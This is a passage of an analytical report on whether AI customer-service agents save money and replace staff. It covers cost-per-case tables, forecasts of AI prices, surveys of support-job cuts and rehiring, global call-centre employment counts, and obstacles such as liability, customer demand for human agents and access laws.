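| Human agents at $6 a case | $1.00 | $2.40 | $0.50 | $3.90 | $6.00 |
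| Offshore agents at $2 a case | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.50 | $2.30 | $2.00 |
| $6 on average, but the cases left over cost $9 | $1.00 | $3.60 | $0.50 | $5.10 | $6.00 |
| $6 a case, with one $5,000 mistake per 1,000 cases | $1.00 | $2.40 | $5.00 | $8.40 | $6.00 |

The third row is probably more realistic than the first, because the AI resolves the easy cases and leaves the long ones to staff. Those longer cases cut the saving from 35% to 15%. The fourth row uses the earlier example of an AI that sends one card in 1,000 to a thief.

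The formula is slightly biased against AI because it leaves out human mistakes. If people also make a $50 mistake in 1% of the cases they handle, the cost is $4.10 with AI and $6.50 without it. With offshore agents, both options cost $2.50.

Actual prices in India are close to this break-even point. Ravindran and colleagues put a managed voice AI service at ₹4 to ₹9 a minute, compared with ₹8 to ₹20 for a human agent. These ranges suggest that the human costs about twice as much, although they say four to five times. An AI that costs half as much per call has to resolve more than half of its calls to save money, even if it makes no mistakes. The figures come from industry pricing guides, since no authoritative study makes the comparison.

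### Will AI support get cheaper or more expensive?

In January, Gartner (2026) forecast that generative AI would cost over $3 per resolved case by 2030, more than many offshore human agents cost. Its reasons were that data centres are becoming more expensive, AI vendors will have to stop subsidising their prices and start making a profit, and companies will give AI more complicated cases, which use more tokens and require expensive specialists to set up.

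Epoch AI's research seems to suggest the opposite. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, found a slower decline of 5 to 10 times a year.

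Both claims could be true, because Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of performance, while Gartner forecasts the whole cost of resolving a case, and the model is only part of that cost. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists other expenses, including the software that coordinates the AI's work, the systems that find documents for it and the controls that keep it within company rules. If a resolved case cost $1.50, including 50 cents for the model, a 13-fold cut in the model's price would reduce the total to $1.04. Further cuts could save at most another four cents.

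Companies may also spend the savings on better models. In the customer-records test described earlier, Claude Opus 5 completed two percentage points more of the tasks than GPT-5.6 Luna, at 40 times the cost. A company that always buys the best model might pay more even as last year's performance becomes almost free.

Vendors also don't have to pass on their savings. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and developers have to recover that money. Price declines also slow with time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years.

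For simple cases, though, Gartner's forecast looks too high. Even at the slower rate, $1 of model fees in 2026 would shrink to about 0.2 cents by 2030, and a company could keep using an old, cheap model to answer "Where's my order?". If it still paid $3, almost all of it would go to software, staff and the vendor's profit, which competition should reduce. Call Centre Helper's *Gartner GenAI Cost Forecast Sparks Industry Pushback* similarly blames poor returns partly on vendors who charge by usage and aren't accountable for results. The forecast is more plausible for long cases that need a strong model and a lot of checking.

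A price of $3 would matter more to companies with cheaper agents. If the AI resolves 60% of cases, $3 per resolution is $1.80 per case tried. In the example, the total would rise to $4.70 for the company with $6 agents, which would still save money, and to $3.10 for the one with $2 agents, which would not. The forecast is therefore mainly a reason to expect offshore call centres to last longer.

For now, support teams are spending a growing share of their budgets on AI. Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May and found that their AI spending had risen by 38% while their overall budgets had risen by 2%. If AI had previously made up 5% of the budget, the rise in AI spending would have used up almost the whole budget increase. But only 11% of leaders said their most mature investment in generative AI had fully met its main objective, HR Dive reports.

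### How many companies have cut staff?

The most direct evidence comes from a Gartner survey of 275 service and support leaders, described in *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026). Of these leaders, 21% said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. Those organisations cut their workforce by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. If they are typical in size and no others cut jobs because of AI, this amounts to about 3.5% of all support jobs. Salesforce made a much larger cut, from about 9,000 support staff to about 5,000, according to Customer Experience Dive.

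The share of companies making cuts has hardly changed. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) asked 321 leaders the same question, and 20% reported cuts. Both samples are small, so the surveys could have missed a change of a few points. But staffing has not changed nearly as much as the best score on the simulated banking cases, which doubled between March and December 2026.

These surveys have no comparison group. They depend on managers knowing why their own organisations cut jobs, and managers can overstate or understate AI's role. An adviser told American Banker that some companies use AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway because they had overhired or their profits had fallen. Other companies have reason not to disclose AI's role. New York requires companies to disclose when AI causes layoffs, but TechTarget reported in summer 2026 that none had yet done so.

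The surveys also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. In the survey Gibson describes, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving human agents to other parts of the business, while only 20% used forced reductions. In an earlier survey, Gartner (2026) found that 63% were reducing frontline staff as people left. Companies can also grow without hiring. TechTarget's *AI should remove friction, not agents, from contact centers* describes an outsourcing firm that cut 45 seconds from its average call with the help of AI, which let its staff handle 27% more calls. The firm would otherwise have needed more people, although nobody there lost a job.

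Employers have so far overestimated how soon they would need fewer staff. About a year ago, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey expected AI to shrink their workforce within 12 months. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* that 14% of respondents to this year's survey said it had. The two surveys may have reached different people, but a gap this large is a reason to discount similar predictions. In spring 2026, for instance, 33% of executives at large national banks told American Banker that they expected significant staff cuts within a year.

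Some companies have already reversed their cuts. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In the later survey, 7% of all leaders said they had rehired after earlier cuts, and another 11% planned to within 18 months. If all of the 7% belong to the 21% that cut jobs because of AI, a third of those companies have already rehired, so the prediction could well come true. However, a company that dismissed 500 people and rehired 20 would count toward the predicted half, even though it had still replaced most of the people it dismissed.

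### What do the job counts show?

Revelio Labs is a company that estimates employment from sources such as online professional profiles. Its *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts call-centre employment worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had grown year on year in every quarter from 2009 until the decline began in 2024. It has since fallen for eight quarters in a row, and the latest fall was the steepest.

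Offshoring can't easily explain the decline in the global count. If an American bank moves 1,000 jobs to Manila, American figures show a loss but the world total doesn't change. A general slump in office work doesn't explain the decline either. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT came out. Since then, it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has continued to grow.

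This makes AI a likely cause, but it doesn't show how much of the decline AI caused. Companies have also improved their websites and apps, which prevents some calls without a language model. Profiles are an imperfect record too, because many call-centre workers don't have one or are slow to update it. The decline began when AI agents still failed most of the simulated airline cases, so the early losses can't be evidence of task parity. Companies can replace people with a worse system, as they did with phone trees.

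People who leave call centres rarely move up. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

In 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall by about 5% between 2024 and 2034, and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks by about 6%. Call centres worldwide have already lost a similar share of their jobs in two and a half years. But the projections don't show how much AI has changed employment so far, because the Bureau bases them largely on past trends, and new technology has usually changed employment gradually.

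The Bureau also expected roughly 340,000 openings a year for customer service representatives, almost all to replace people leaving the occupation. That is about 12% of the occupation's workforce, so employers could cut jobs quickly without dismissing anyone by not replacing those who leave.

McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to find a different kind of work over the next decade. The range is 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour. Office and administrative support is one of the main declining groups.

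The largest figure for white-collar work as a whole comes from *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study the labour market. It reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired.

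Much less of the change in this study can be attributed to AI than in the call-centre count. The old trend could have ended for other reasons, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The decline also began only a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few offices could have used AI to do much of their work. The evidence on junior jobs is a little more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

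InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) describes updated research from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which used payroll records to compare young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The research found that the gap in employment between the two groups had widened to 19% by mid-2026. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies and computing jobs, or account for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. These checks rule out some of the explanations that the white-collar study leaves open.

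Even so, the Stanford researchers call their results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they allow for education and is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widespread. The most relevant finding for clerical work is that employment fell among young workers in jobs based on written rules and manuals, and rose among experienced workers in jobs that people learn through practice. We would expect this if AI can follow an office manual but lacks the knowledge of a clerk who has worked there for years.

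### What separates ability from replacement?

Intercom and Forrester named unwritten procedures and untidy records as obstacles. These matter most to small companies, because fixing them costs a company with few cases about as much as one with many.

Suppose it costs $200,000 to write down the procedures, clean up the records and connect the AI to the company's systems, and the AI then saves $2.10 per case, as in the first example. The company needs about 95,000 cases to recover its money, which takes a month for a contact centre with 100,000 cases a month and almost eight years for one with 1,000. This is consistent with Forrester's forecast that the largest contact centres will cut the most jobs.

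Liability can keep people in a job even when AI makes fewer mistakes than they do. Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot had promised. Indian law requires a person to sign off a company's statutory audit, as Ravindran and colleagues point out, so AI can prepare the accounts but can't replace the auditor who answers for them. An accounts department may keep a manager to approve large payments for the same reason. The cost formula should include that manager's time too. If someone spends two minutes checking each of the AI's cases, each check costs about 69 cents at $20.59 an hour, the median wage of American customer service representatives in May 2024.

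Some companies have also cut staff before they knew whether the AI could do the work. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had not properly assessed whether it needed the roles, and let the employees keep their jobs.

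The bank's bot may have worked as designed. If it kept 2,000 calls a week from reaching staff but 3,000 more customers called for other reasons, the bank would still have needed more people. Klarna's partial retreat in the same year was about a different problem, quality. In Gibson's article, the Gartner analyst Kathy Ross describes a "cut fast, rehire later" trap, in which companies cut staff based on what they expect AI to do, then have to recruit and train replacements.

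Customer preferences are another obstacle. In a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, 50% said generative AI made dealing with companies easier, but 87% said it was essential to be able to reach a person, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Customers Want Access to Human Agents From Companies Using GenAI* (2026). A company that hides this option might raise its resolution rate but lose customers.

Some governments want to require companies to offer access to a human agent. A Spanish law published in December 2025 requires large companies to let customers speak to a person on request, and gave them a year to comply. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would let callers who reach an AI ask for a transfer to a human agent in the United States. These rules differ from the disclosure laws described earlier, because a company could announce that its agent is an AI and still offer no way to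 reach a person.

Gartner predicted in January that such rules would increase the number of cases people handle by 30% by 2028. In the first example, human agents would then handle 52 of every 100 cases instead of 40, and the average cost would rise from $3.90 to $4.62. That is still well below $6, so access laws would probably slow replacement without ending it. Looking only at the average cost would understate their effect on staffing, because the company needs enough people for busy times.

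Laws could also restrict the layoffs themselves. TechTarget reports that Chinese courts have limited companies' ability to cut staff because of AI, and that a California bill would require 60 days' notice of dismissals caused by technology. The notice period would delay a cut by two months, which is short compared with the other obstacles.

### Do organisations set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what the technology can do. But they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. On their view, a bank could have an excellent AI agent in 2027 and still spend years rewriting its procedures, agreeing on who is liable for mistakes and persuading its customers.

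The staffing surveys fit this view well. The share of companies cutting support jobs stayed at about a fifth in a year when AI agents improved a lot, and it should have risen noticeably if capability set the pace of job cuts. However, the share would also have changed little if companies were waiting for AI to reach a certain reliability and would then all cut jobs at about the same time.

One reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that falling prices will shorten the delay. If AI becomes good enough to write down a company's procedures and build the connections itself, the set-up cost in the earlier example might drop from $200,000 to $20,000. The small contact centre would then recover its money in under ten months instead of almost eight years. Cheaper models would also let a company use a second AI to check every action of the first, which should reduce costly mistakes.

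New companies could shorten it further. An insurer founded in 2027 could write its rules for AI agents from the start, keep its records in one system and never hire a large support team. If that made its policies cheaper, it would take customers from older insurers. The older companies would then lose support jobs even if they had never reorganised.

This is plausible for online shops, where customers can switch easily, but less plausible for banks and insurers, which need licences and whose customers rarely switch. Even young, digital companies with well-known AI agents, such as Klarna and Nubank, still rely on human agents.

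Customer service jobs are also disappearing far more slowly than the boldest forecast requires. Forrester predicts that 49% of them will be gone by the end of 2030, which would require the industry to cut about 20% of its remaining jobs every 18 months. Only a fifth of companies have cut staff because of AI, and their cuts averaged 16.7% over 18 months.
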